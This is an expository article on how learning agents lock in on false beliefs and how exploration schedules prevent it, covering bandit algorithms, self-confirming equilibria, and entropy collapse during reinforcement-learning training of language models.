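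A single reward from B would refute the hell hypothesis, but the agent never takes B. In general, if the hell hypothesis has 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary beliefs, the agent departs from the policy only when it expects less than about ε reward from following it. Such a prior can also make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so that it does worse than guessing by coin toss.

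AIXI does learn to predict the rewards from its own course of action accurately. Its lasting errors are about actions it doesn't take, as with the simplest averaging agent.

Patience doesn't solve the problem. The patient seller kept trying price B for longer because a good price would earn money for a long time, but a patient agent that fears permanent punishment has more to lose by exploring. The problem also isn't limited to AIXI. Leike and Hutter point out that nearly any Bayesian learner can have a dogmatic prior if its designer may choose the weights freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction by giving each environment a heavily weighted copy that differs only in punishing departures from the policy. An agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes can avoid the problem in a class of environments where it can always get from any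 situation back to any other, because no punishment there is permanent.

One objection is that nobody would choose such a strange prior. AIXI's prior usually favours environments with short programs, so it depends on the programming language, and a dogmatic prior corresponds to an odd language in which hell has a short program. Leike and Hutter agree that such languages are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen language and some standard one. For ε = 0.01, however, running the standard language on the odd one takes only seven extra bits, and someone still has to choose the standard. A more direct solution is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts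 on it, so it sometimes acts on the 1% hypothesis.

### Beliefs about moves that nobody makes

In a game, a player's rewards depend on what other players do. A player who never makes a certain move never finds out how the others would have responded to it.

Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already serves. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 0. The entrant meets a new incumbent in each round, and all incumbents behave alike, so no incumbent gains by building a reputation for toughness.

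If the entrant enters, the incumbent gets 1 from sharing and 0 from fighting, so it does better by sharing. But suppose the entrant believes that the incumbent would fight with probability b. The entrant then expects to get (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b from entering, which is negative if b is above 1/2. With b = 0.95, the entrant stays out, gets the 0 it expected, and never observes anything that contradicts its belief about fighting.

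Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this situation *self-confirming equilibrium* in a 1993 paper. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, which are correct about everything the player observes but may be wrong about moves that never come up. A *Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept in game theory, is stricter because each player's choice must be best against what the others would really do, including in situations that never arise.

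The table lists the three stable combinations in which each firm has one definite plan. Its last column uses *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975.

| Entrant | What the incumbent would do | What the entrant believes | Self-confirming | Nash | Trembling-hand perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Share | Share | Yes | Yes | Yes |
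| Stays out | Fight | Fight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stays out | Share | Fight | Yes | No | No |

In the middle row, the entrant correctly expects the incumbent to fight. Planning to fight doesn't reduce the incumbent's profit as long as nobody enters. In the last row, the entrant is wrong to expect a fight and gives up a profit of 1 in every round.

With three players, false beliefs can sustain an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. In a game of the kind Fudenberg and Levine discuss, players 1 and 2 each get a payoff of 1 if both stay. If either leaves, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing who left. Left gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 nothing, and right does the opposite. Player 1 stays only if it thinks left has a probability of at most 1/3, and player 2 stays only if it thinks the same of right. Both can stay forever with these contradictory beliefs about player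 3, because neither ever sees player 3 move. If both knew player 3's real plan, at least one would leave.

### Imagined trembles and real trials

Selten assumed that every player's hand may "tremble", so that each possible move has at least a small probability. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the probability of a tremble shrinks to zero.

Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. Sharing then gives the incumbent ε more on average than fighting, so the incumbent should plan to share, however small ε is. This rules out the middle row, where the incumbent plans to fight. If the incumbent fights by mistake with probability δ, entering is worth 1 − 2δ to the entrant, which is positive for small δ. The entrant therefore enters, and only the top row remains.

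These trembles are part of a theorist's calculation about the game. They give the incumbent a reason to plan sensibly, but they give the entrant no observations. The last row fails Selten's test because the definition, like Nash equilibrium, already assumes that the entrant knows how the incumbent would respond. A real entrant that expects the price war and never enters can hold that belief forever, whatever equilibrium the theorist calculates.

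If the entrant actually enters once, it sees the incumbent share. If all incumbents always respond in the same way, one trial settles the matter. By its own estimate, the entrant loses 1 with probability b, and with probability 1 − b it gains 1 in this and every later round, for a total of 1/(1 − β). A trial is worthwhile if the odds of sharing are above 1 − β, the same threshold as in the pricing example. With b = 0.95 the odds are 1 to 19, so an entrant with β = 0.9 rationally stays out and keeps its false belief, while one with β = 0.99 enters and learns that the incumbent shares. An entrant that is completely certain of a price war never enters, however patient it is.

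Trials only correct false beliefs about what the others do. If incumbents did fight every time, a trial would confirm the entrant's belief, and the entrant would go back to staying out. Trials can disrupt the middle row only because fighting a real entry hurts the incumbents, which gives them a reason to change their response.

Trials may also be too rare to test a move that comes up only after two players have both departed from their usual play. If each player independently experiments in 1% of rounds, such a move comes up in about 1 round in 10,000. If each player's rate of experimenting falls like 1/t, both keep experimenting forever, but the chance that they experiment in the same round falls like 1/t². These chances have a finite sum over all rounds, so from some round on the move never comes up again. Selten's definition still requires a sensible response at that move, because an imagined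 tremble needs only a positive probability.

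## Choosing how to keep every action in use

An agent avoids lock-in if it tries each action often enough to correct its errors about that action. In the example with A and B, which give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, about fifty tries of each are usually enough. The methods below differ in when the agent makes these tries, which actions it tries, and how much reward it gives up by doing so.

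### A constant floor

The simplest rule sets aside a fixed share r of rounds in which the agent picks one of the K actions uniformly at random. In all other rounds it takes the action with the highest average. Every action then has a probability of at least ε = r/K, which is the *exploration floor*. (Most authors call this rule ε-greedy and use ε for the share of random rounds, not for the floor.)

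With two actions and r = 5%, the floor is 0.025. The agent that had the unlucky start rates B at 0. If B is rewarded at its usual rate from then on, four more tries raise B's average above 0.6. The agent takes about 160 rounds to make those tries at this floor, and would never make them without a floor.

A random choice picks the worse action half the time and then loses 0.2 on average. The expected loss from exploration is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. This is far less than the 200,000 an agent locked in on A would lose in that time, but the loss continues long after the agent has ranked the actions correctly. The floor is too high if the agent keeps trying a clearly worse action at the same rate and its average reward stays a fixed distance below the best action's. If an action still has only a handful of tries late in the run, the floor is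 too low.

Some experimenters accept the permanent loss from continued random exploration. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) tests random exploration only at fixed rates, because earlier experiments by Vermorel and Mohri had found no practical advantage in lowering the rate over time.

### A floor that shrinks

Another random try is worth less once the agent has plenty of evidence, so the agent can explore less as time passes. A floor proportional to 1/t still passes the summation test. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a schedule of this kind that goes back to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The share of random rounds is

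r_t = K/(d²t),

or 1 while this formula gives more than 1. The number d is a guess at the smallest gap. If d is below the true gap, regret grows only like K log T/d².

With d = 0.1 in the example, r_t is 200/t. The agent chooses at random for the first 200 rounds and in about 1,700 of the remaining 999,800. Its expected loss from exploration is 190, compared with 5,000 for the constant floor.

How much this saves depends on the guess d. With d = 0.01, the same formula makes the agent choose at random in about 98,000 rounds and lose 9,800, almost twice as much as with the constant floor. With d = 1, it gives each action only about 14 random tries in a million rounds, too few to rank A and B reliably. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the method works well in practice but quickly gets worse unless d is just below the true gap.

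An agent that doesn't know the gap can shrink the share more slowly. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the schedule r_t = (K log t/t)^(1/3), and Foster and Rakhlin give a similar formula for a fixed share when the length of the run is known. Neither formula contains the gap. With either one, exploration takes up a number of rounds of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) shows that if the share shrinks like 1/t^(1−α), regret is at least of order T^α, whereas a share proportional to 1/t adds regret of only order log T.

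The table compares four schedules for two actions with a gap of 0.2.

| Share of random rounds | Random rounds in the first million | Expected loss from them | Random tries of each action in the second half-million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| 200/t (d = 0.1) | 1,900 | 190 | 69 |
| 20,000/t (d = 0.01) | 98,000 | 9,800 | 6,900 |
| (2 log t/t)^(1/3) | 44,000 | 4,400 | 8,300 |

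The schedule that loses the least reward to exploration makes very few random tries late in the run. That does no harm if the rewards never change and the early tries ranked the actions correctly. The warning sign is an action that the agent has almost stopped trying while its average reward is still based on a few dozen results.

### Softmax with a temperature

Random rounds give every action the same probability, so an agent with one good alternative and fifty hopeless ones spends most of its exploration on the hopeless ones. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* suggests using a softmax policy instead, also called Boltzmann exploration. This policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's average reward so far and τ is a *temperature*. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a temperature close to zero makes it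 nearly greedy.

At a constant temperature, every action has a positive minimum probability, because averages between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. But this minimum can be tiny, and an action's probability comes closest to it when the agent badly underrates the action, which is when the agent most needs to try it more.

| Rule | Probability of B while its average is 0 and A's is 0.6 | Expected loss per million rounds once both averages are right |
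|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 0.2 | 4.7% | 54,000 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.25% | 24,000 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.05 | 1 in 163,000 | 3,600 |
| 5% random rounds | 2.5% | 5,000 |

In this example the floor is the better bargain. A softmax agent that returned to B as readily would lose several times as much.

Could the agent lower the temperature over time and get the best of both? Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, show that it generally can't if all the actions share one schedule. Their argument uses η = 1/τ and has two halves:

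1. Suppose the agent knows both averages exactly. It takes the worse action with a probability of about exp(−ηΔ). For regret to stay of order log T, this probability has to shrink like 1/t, so η has to grow at least as fast as log t/Δ. In the example, that is 5 log t.
2. Now suppose the agent doesn't know the averages. One action always pays 1/2, and the better one has failed on its first tries and has an average of 0. The better action's probability is then about exp(−η/2). If η is c log t with c above 2, this is t^(−c/2), which has a finite sum, so the agent may never take the better action again.

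The two demands conflict whenever the gap is below 1/2, because log t/Δ is then larger than 2 log t. The paper concludes that every monotone schedule performs suboptimally, but its argument for the 2 log t limit strictly covers only schedules that exceed it from the first round. A schedule can avoid the limit by keeping η low at first. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give one that holds η at 1 for the first 16eK log T/Δ² rounds and then raises it sharply. In the example, with a million rounds, the first phase lasts about 30,000 rounds. The agent needs to know both Δ and T to set the length of this phase, and the result is little more than exploring first and committing afterwards.

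Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' better remedy gives each action its own temperature. Softmax choice is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every action's score and picking the action with the highest total. The remedy scales each action's noise by C/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action and C is a constant. After a single failed try, B's noise stays large however long the agent stays on A, and with C = 1/2 the agent has a more than 10% chance of picking B in every round. This variant keeps regret within order K log²T/Δ even when the gap and the number of rounds are unknown. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) repairs the rule more simply by adding some purely random choice. The amount can be arbitrarily small, but the regret bounds fail if it is zero.

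A softmax agent's temperature is falling too fast if an action's probability drops close to zero when the agent has tried that action only a few times. The temperature is too high if the probabilities of clearly worse actions stop falling.

### An entropy bonus

A policy-gradient learner has no table of averages to divide by a temperature. Its designer can reward it for keeping its options open by adding a multiple of the policy entropy to the objective. Policy entropy is the average of −log π(a) over the agent's own choices, where π(a) is the probability of the action it takes. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) writes the new objective as the expected value of

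r(a) − τ log π(a),

and the policy that maximises it is the softmax policy with temperature τ and the true average rewards as scores. The last column of the temperature table therefore also gives the cost of a constant entropy bonus. With τ = 0.05, the agent ends up taking A in 1.8% of rounds forever.

The bonus changes the slope for B's score from π(1 − π)Δ to

π(1 − π)[Δ + τ log((1 − π)/π)],

where π is B's probability. The extra term grows as π shrinks. At π = 0.001 and τ = 0.05, it raises the bracket from 0.2 to 0.55. The factor π(1 − π) is still there, though, so the learner speeds up by less than three times and remains very slow.

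The agent can calculate the bonus from its own probabilities without taking B, so the bonus limits how far a run of rewards from A can lower B's probability. Each reward from A lowers B's score and the bonus raises it. Because A's average reward is 0.6, the two effects balance when B's probability π is roughly exp(−0.6/τ), which gives about the same probabilities as the middle column of the temperature table. A small bonus therefore keeps B's probability above zero, but so low that the agent almost never tries B.

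*Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) points out that a learner with a constant τ can't converge to the best policy, because the bonus stops it from becoming deterministic. The paper lowers τ in stages and proves convergence without knowing the gap, but the proof assumes the learner has exact gradients, so missing evidence is not a problem. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) gives the first proof of global convergence for entropy-regularised softmax learning from sampled results.

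The right τ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 without changing τ makes the bonus a tenth as strong relative to the rewards. The bonus is too weak if entropy drops sharply before the agent has compared the actions, and too strong if entropy levels off while the average reward is still below that of the best action.

### Exp3, with and without mixing

Exp3 is an algorithm for payoffs that follow no fixed distribution. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, developed it for a gambler who makes no statistical assumptions about the slot machines. The version in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi works with losses, which are 1 minus the reward:

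1. Take an action at random according to the current probabilities.
2. Divide the observed loss by the probability of that action, and add the result to the action's running total. Leave the other totals alone.
3. Make each action's new probability proportional to exp(−η × total).

This is the natural policy gradient from the earlier section with a baseline of 1, the highest possible reward. Every failure of A therefore makes B more likely, even if the agent hasn't taken B for a long time. With a suitable η, expected regret is at most √(2TK log K) for any payoffs fixed in advance. For two actions and a million rounds, this bound is about 1,700.

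Individual runs can do much worse than the average, because dividing by a small probability makes the estimates jump. The traditional cure is to mix in some uniform choice, so that each action's probability becomes

(1 − γ) · (its share of the total weight) + γ/K.

No loss estimate can then exceed K/γ. As with any other floor, the agent keeps taking bad actions after it has recognised them as bad. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, shows that guarantees can hold with high probability without such mixing, and notes that many researchers had thought it essential.

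Neu's agent divides the loss by p + γ, where p is the action's probability, instead of mixing in uniform exploration. No estimate exceeds 1/γ, and the estimate averages p/(p + γ) times the true loss. That factor is nearly 1 for a common action but only 1/2 for an action whose probability is γ, so the agent rates rarely used actions as better than they are and gradually returns to them. Neu calls this *implicit exploration*. For two actions, a million rounds and 99% confidence, it lowers the best regret bound from about 16,800 to about 9,200.

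Neu also ran a test with ten actions over a million rounds. One action was best in the first half, and the one that had been worst became much better in the second half. Across a wide range of settings, implicit exploration did far better than the mixed version and was more robust than plain Exp3. But in several experiments the agent still took every action roughly √T times, or about 1,000 times in a million rounds, though nothing in the rule forces it to. An agent can therefore do without explicit mixing, but Neu leaves open whether it must try every action that often to perform well.

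When payoffs come from fixed distributions, Exp3 is a cautious choice, because its regret bound grows like √T while other rules achieve log T. A large jump in the probabilities after one result from a rare action is a sign that η is too high or γ is too low.

### Thompson sampling

The rule Thompson proposed in 1933 makes the agent explore more when it is more uncertain. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's average reward. In each round, it draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw.

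Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the agent at first considers all average rewards between 0 and 1 equally likely. After B's one failure, B's distribution has density 2(1 − x). Even if the agent is certain that A's average is 0.6, B's draw exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the agent returns to B after about six rounds on average. This probability stays the same until the agent tries B again, because only a result from B changes B's distribution. If B fails on all of its first m tries, the probability falls to 0.4^(m+1), so the agent gives up on B gradually, and only as it sees more failures.

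Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that theoretical results for Thompson sampling lagged decades behind the rule itself, but that researchers have now proved it achieves logarithmic regret. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) adds a regret bound of order √(KT log T). Thompson sampling achieves both bounds without a guess at the gap. It also applies to problems where one action's result gives information about other actions. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through examples such as finding the shortest route and choosing which products to stock.

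The rule works only as well as the distributions it uses. If the designer starts the agent with as much confidence against B as fifty straight failures would justify, B's probability is 0.4⁵¹, or about 5 in 10²¹, which is positive but too small for the agent to try B in practice. A vanishing probability for an action with very few real tries suggests that the prior is too narrow or the noise model underestimates the noise.

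### Returning without randomness

Positive probabilities are one way to get enough tries, and not the only one. UCB1 gives one action a probability of one in every round, yet the agent still returns to the others. The version in the first section used the total number of rounds, T. A version that uses the current round t instead gives each action the score

Q + √(2 log t/n),

where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action. While the agent neglects B, n stays fixed and log t keeps growing, so B's bonus rises without limit and at some point lifts B above the rest.

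In the example, UCB1 takes A about 660 times in a million rounds and loses about 130, without needing the gap as an input. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most 555.

How few tries could a rule get away with? Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that does well on every problem of this kind must take a worse action at least about log T/kl times in the long run. Here kl measures how hard it is to mistake the worse action's results for the best one's. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.8,

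kl = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105,

which gives about 130 tries in a million rounds. An agent that made fewer would do badly on some other problem, where A looks the same at first but is really the better action.

Aiming for this minimum is risky. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that rules with the lowest possible expected regret have a heavy tail of very bad runs. In a typical bad run, the best action starts with poor results, and the agent then hardly ever takes it. In the example, B fails m times in a row with probability 0.2^m, and a rule that explores the bare minimum then waits until about round 2.5^m to try it again. After ten failures, that is about round 9,500. UCB1, which explores more, would be ready to try B again by round 7.

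With 0-or-1 rewards like these, the chance of a wait longer than x rounds falls roughly like 1/x^1.76. For most continuous reward distributions, Fan and Glynn find that the chance of a regret above x falls only like 1/x. If the agent explores 1 + b times as much, the chance falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b), so extra exploration makes large regrets much rarer. In a clinical trial, where one bad run would give many patients the worse drug, exploring more than the minimum seems clearly right. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to much broader classes of rewards.

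### When rewards drift

If the best action can change, an agent with a vanishing floor can lock in again, because its random tries become ever rarer. Rules without a floor can have the same problem. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that any rule with logarithmic regret under fixed rewards, including UCB1, can have regret of order T/log T or more when rewards can change abruptly. An agent that takes an action only about log T times in T rounds leaves gaps of about T/log T rounds between tries, and it can miss a change that happens in such a gap.

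A constant floor ensures that the agent keeps getting new evidence about every action, but the agent must also discount old evidence. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) gives an example in which A always pays 1/2, while B pays 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. If the agent acts at random in 5% of a million rounds, it has seen about 12,500 zeros from B by the halfway point. B's average can't overtake A's until the agent has seen as many ones, which takes the whole second half at the same rate of tries. The agent loses about 240,000 in reward. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that the loss over T rounds is at least T/8 for every share of random rounds, and they show that a single change can also make UCB's loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

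The agent recovers much faster if it weights recent results more heavily. If it moves each average a fixed 5% of the way towards every new reward, B's average passes 1/2 after 14 new tries, which take about 560 rounds at the same floor. The drawback is that the averages never settle, because each one depends mostly on the last few dozen results.

Garivier and Moulines apply the same idea to UCB, either by discounting old rewards or by using only those from a window of recent rounds. A short window discards results needed to tell similar actions apart, while a long one keeps outdated results. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that every window length has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3), even when the rewards change at most once. Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3 for changing payoffs, keeps regret to order √T in the same setting, apart from logarithmic factors. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for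 Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) also describes methods that detect changes in the rewards and respond to them. These methods suit rewards that change rarely and abruptly.

### When there are many situations

A news site that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of visitor and chooses among ten headlines has 10,000 averages to learn. With a million visitors and 1% random choices, each headline gets about one random showing per kind of visitor. That is too little data to estimate the averages, even though the floor gives every headline a positive probability of being shown.

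The site can do better if it assumes that similar visitors behave similarly and fits one model to all the results. *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making* (2020) studies this approach with a linear model and a share of random rounds that shrinks over time. If the model is correct, the random rounds account for most of the regret, so the site should shrink their share as fast as it safely can. If the model is wrong, regret may grow in proportion to time however fast the share shrinks.

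Variety among visitors can also supply the exploration, as the section on greedy agents explained. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) cites a test in which the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. This is good evidence that a large floor is often unnecessary when situations vary.

### When someone will reuse the records

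UCB1 is a poor choice if analysts will later use the records to estimate how another policy would have done, because importance weighting can't handle actions that UCB1 had zero probability of taking. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing estimators fail drastically on such records, and uses the randomness in users' clicks instead. An agent with a floor on its action probabilities avoids this problem if it stores the probability of each action it takes.

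A floor makes the estimate possible but not necessarily precise. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) uses the *effective sample size* to judge the precision in advance. A common formula is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If a site showed headline B to 1% of 100,000 visitors and wants to estimate what would happen at 50%, its effective sample size is only about 4,000 visitors.

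According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026), uniform randomisation is the safest policy when nobody knows which policies or rewards matter, but it can be very wasteful when some of this is known. In the paper's simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, the policy under evaluation chose among the ten best. A thousand records from a policy that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from uniform choice. If analysts know both the success rates and the policy they want to evaluate, they should ideally choose each action with probability proportional to its probability under that policy times the square root of its success rate. For a site that knows less, Douglas and colleagues suggest softmax and similar policies that choose the current favourites more often.

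### What to check

1. **Trial counts.** Count how often the agent has taken each action, both in total and in the most recent tenth of the run. With rewards of 0 or 1 like those in the example, it needs about 50 tries of each action to detect a gap of 0.2, 200 for 0.1 and 20,000 for 0.01. If the agent keeps separate averages for different situations, count the tries in each situation. For UCB rules, use these counts instead of the probabilities in the next check.
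2. **The smallest action probability.** Record it in every round and add it up over the rounds that remain, assuming that the agent doesn't take the action in the meantime. The total is roughly the number of tries that the most neglected action can still expect. If it is below about ten, the agent has in effect dropped that action, even though the probability is positive.
3. **Recovery after a swap.** Halfway through a test run, exchange the rewards of the best action and a neglected one without telling the agent. Measure how many rounds pass before it takes the new best action most of the time. Then repeat the test with a later swap. If recovery takes longer in proportion to the age of the run, the agent is holding on to old results or exploring less and less. If it never recovers, it was locked in before the swap. On a live service, an engineer can run the same test by exchanging the two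 actions behind their labels, as long as no single try can do lasting damage.

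## Detecting and treating the failure in language models

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a softmax policy over its vocabulary. For reinforcement learning, developers often use problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions and coding tasks. The model samples several answers to each problem, and the program scores them. The update then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely.

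An answer that the model never samples gets no score, so training can't reinforce it. Its probability may still change, because all answers depend on the same network, but the change isn't based on evidence about that answer. Suppose a model gives a correct method a probability of 1 in 10,000 and samples eight answers each time it sees the problem. On average, the method will appear once every 1,250 times the model sees the problem, but most training runs use each problem only a few times.

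### When every answer gets the same score

A popular algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each answer with the others in its group, meaning the answers the model sampled for the same problem. The *advantage* of an answer with score r is

A = (r − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

and the update is proportional to it. If one of eight answers is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right answer's advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right.

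If a model's success rate on a problem is 1%, 92% of groups of eight answers are all wrong, and at 99% the same share are all right. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have equal scores. GRPO therefore learns most reliably from problems of medium difficulty, and it gets no update from problems the model always solves or never solves.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop such problems from each batch. This saves computing time but doesn't help the model with problems it always fails. Larger groups of answers help a little, although a model with a 1% success rate needs 69 answers for an even chance of at least one success. Partial credit can help more, because two wrong answers may then get different scores.

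### How rewarding likely answers lowers entropy

A language model's policy entropy at each position in an answer is the average of −log π(a), where a is the next token. If the next token is equally likely to be either of two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06. *Token-level policy entropy*, written H below, is the average of this entropy over all positions in the sampled answers.

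A low average entropy per token still allows many different texts. An average of 0.07 over 1,000 tokens adds up to 70, the same entropy as a choice among about 10³⁰ equally likely texts. Many of these may differ only in wording, though, so H is an indirect measure of how many methods the model tries.

Cui and colleagues derive how one small policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes the entropy at a given position:

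change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a)).

When likely tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy. If two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. Adding 0.5 to the likely answer's softmax score lowers the entropy to 0.24, while adding 0.5 to the rare one's raises it to 0.43.

Before reinforcement learning starts, a model's likely answers are already right more often than its unlikely ones, so most rewards go to likely tokens. The model then samples unlikely tokens less often, so they have fewer chances to earn rewards that would raise entropy again. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy problems.

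Entropy can fall very fast. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. Researchers call this *entropy collapse*.

### The price of accuracy in entropy

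Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and coding without any measure to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. They found that accuracy R on test problems followed entropy closely along the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. At H = 0 the formula gives R = b − a, which is the highest accuracy the model can reach by this route. The gain still to come at entropy H is a · (exp(H) − 1). A model that starts at H = 0.5 can gain 0.65a, and by the time H has fallen to 0.05 it has made 92% of that gain. More training adds almost nothing after that.

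For the Qwen2.5 family, Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for a given model.

A good fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy or sets its limit. Accuracy rises and levels off during training while entropy falls and levels off, so a curve with two adjustable constants could link them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, because researchers who used other models, or training data from other policies, saw different patterns. The limit b − a also applies only to runs that stay on the curve, and most treatments are meant to move runs off it.

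### A run that stopped exploring

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) documents a run that went wrong, in which Qwen3-4B was trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps because nothing in the training kept it up.

As entropy fell, the model settled on its usual phrasings, search queries and first guesses. The answers in each group became more alike and so did their scores, leaving smaller differences from which to compute advantages. Learning stalled, but nothing crashed and the reward looked acceptable. According to Verma, further training made the problem worse because each step reinforced the same narrow habits.

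A second run failed faster and more visibly. Verma trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, to fix software bugs and rewarded it only if the repaired program passed its tests. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and by then the model's outputs were only about four tokens long.

Verma describes falling entropy and vanishing differences between scores as two measurements of the same failure. That fits both of these runs, but a model with high entropy also gets equal scores if a problem is so hard that all its varied attempts fail.

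### Better results with less entropy, and worse with more

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO, which makes eight successive updates from each batch of answers, with a strict version that samples new answers after every update. The strict version averaged 50.1% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for ordinary GRPO. Entropy collapsed in both versions, so higher entropy does not explain the difference. Sampling new answers after every update may not explain all of it, because the strict version also used a higher learning rate.

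An entropy bonus can also make a model's text more varied without helping it find more solutions. When Xu and colleagues added one to ordinary GRPO, average accuracy rose to 47.8%, but the share of AIME24 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries fell from 59.8% to 50.1%. AIME24 has only 30 competition problems, so the drop is about three problems, but the same measure also fell on the other three benchmarks they checked. Late in training, entropy grew out of control and the answers became much longer.

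Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, separated entropy from accuracy by replacing the checking program with a coin toss, so the scores carried no information about which answers were right. They trained models with and without *clipping*, which limits how far the updates from one batch of answers can move a token's probability. With clipping, entropy fell steadily and accuracy sometimes dropped, while without it entropy rose and accuracy often improved. One model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before oversized updates ruined the model at around step 150.

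The covariance formula predicts no change in entropy here, because random scores are unrelated to the answers' probabilities. The prediction is wrong because the formula leaves out clipping and the effects of larger steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy doesn't determine accuracy in either direction. Their experiment is good evidence against a fixed law relating the two, but it differs greatly from ordinary training, where the model is worse off if it doesn't sample a correct answer.

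Low entropy did less harm when the model was strong and the problems were easy for it, because the model already put most of its probability on correct answers. On harder problems, the Qwen model's performance with clipping fluctuated and improved little.

### Telling a model that has learned from one that is stuck

A model that has learned its task, like one that is stuck, has low entropy, a flat reward and many groups with equal scores. Telling them apart requires looking at individual problems.

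Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of problems correctly on average. The first always solves the same 60% of the problems and always fails the rest. Every group of answers it produces has equal scores, so it gets no update and stops learning with 40% of the problems unsolved. The second has a 60% chance of solving each problem on any try. Fewer than 2% of its groups of eight answers have equal scores, so it can learn from nearly all of them, and it finds at least one right answer to nearly every problem within eight tries.

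Several records help to separate the two cases:

- **Equal-score groups, split by score.** If nearly all are entirely right, the model has mastered these problems and needs harder ones. If many are entirely wrong, it is stuck on them or they were always beyond it.
- **Success within many tries.** A model that has merely become more reliable still solves as many problems in 32 tries as it did before. If that number falls while single-try accuracy rises, the model is losing methods that used to work.
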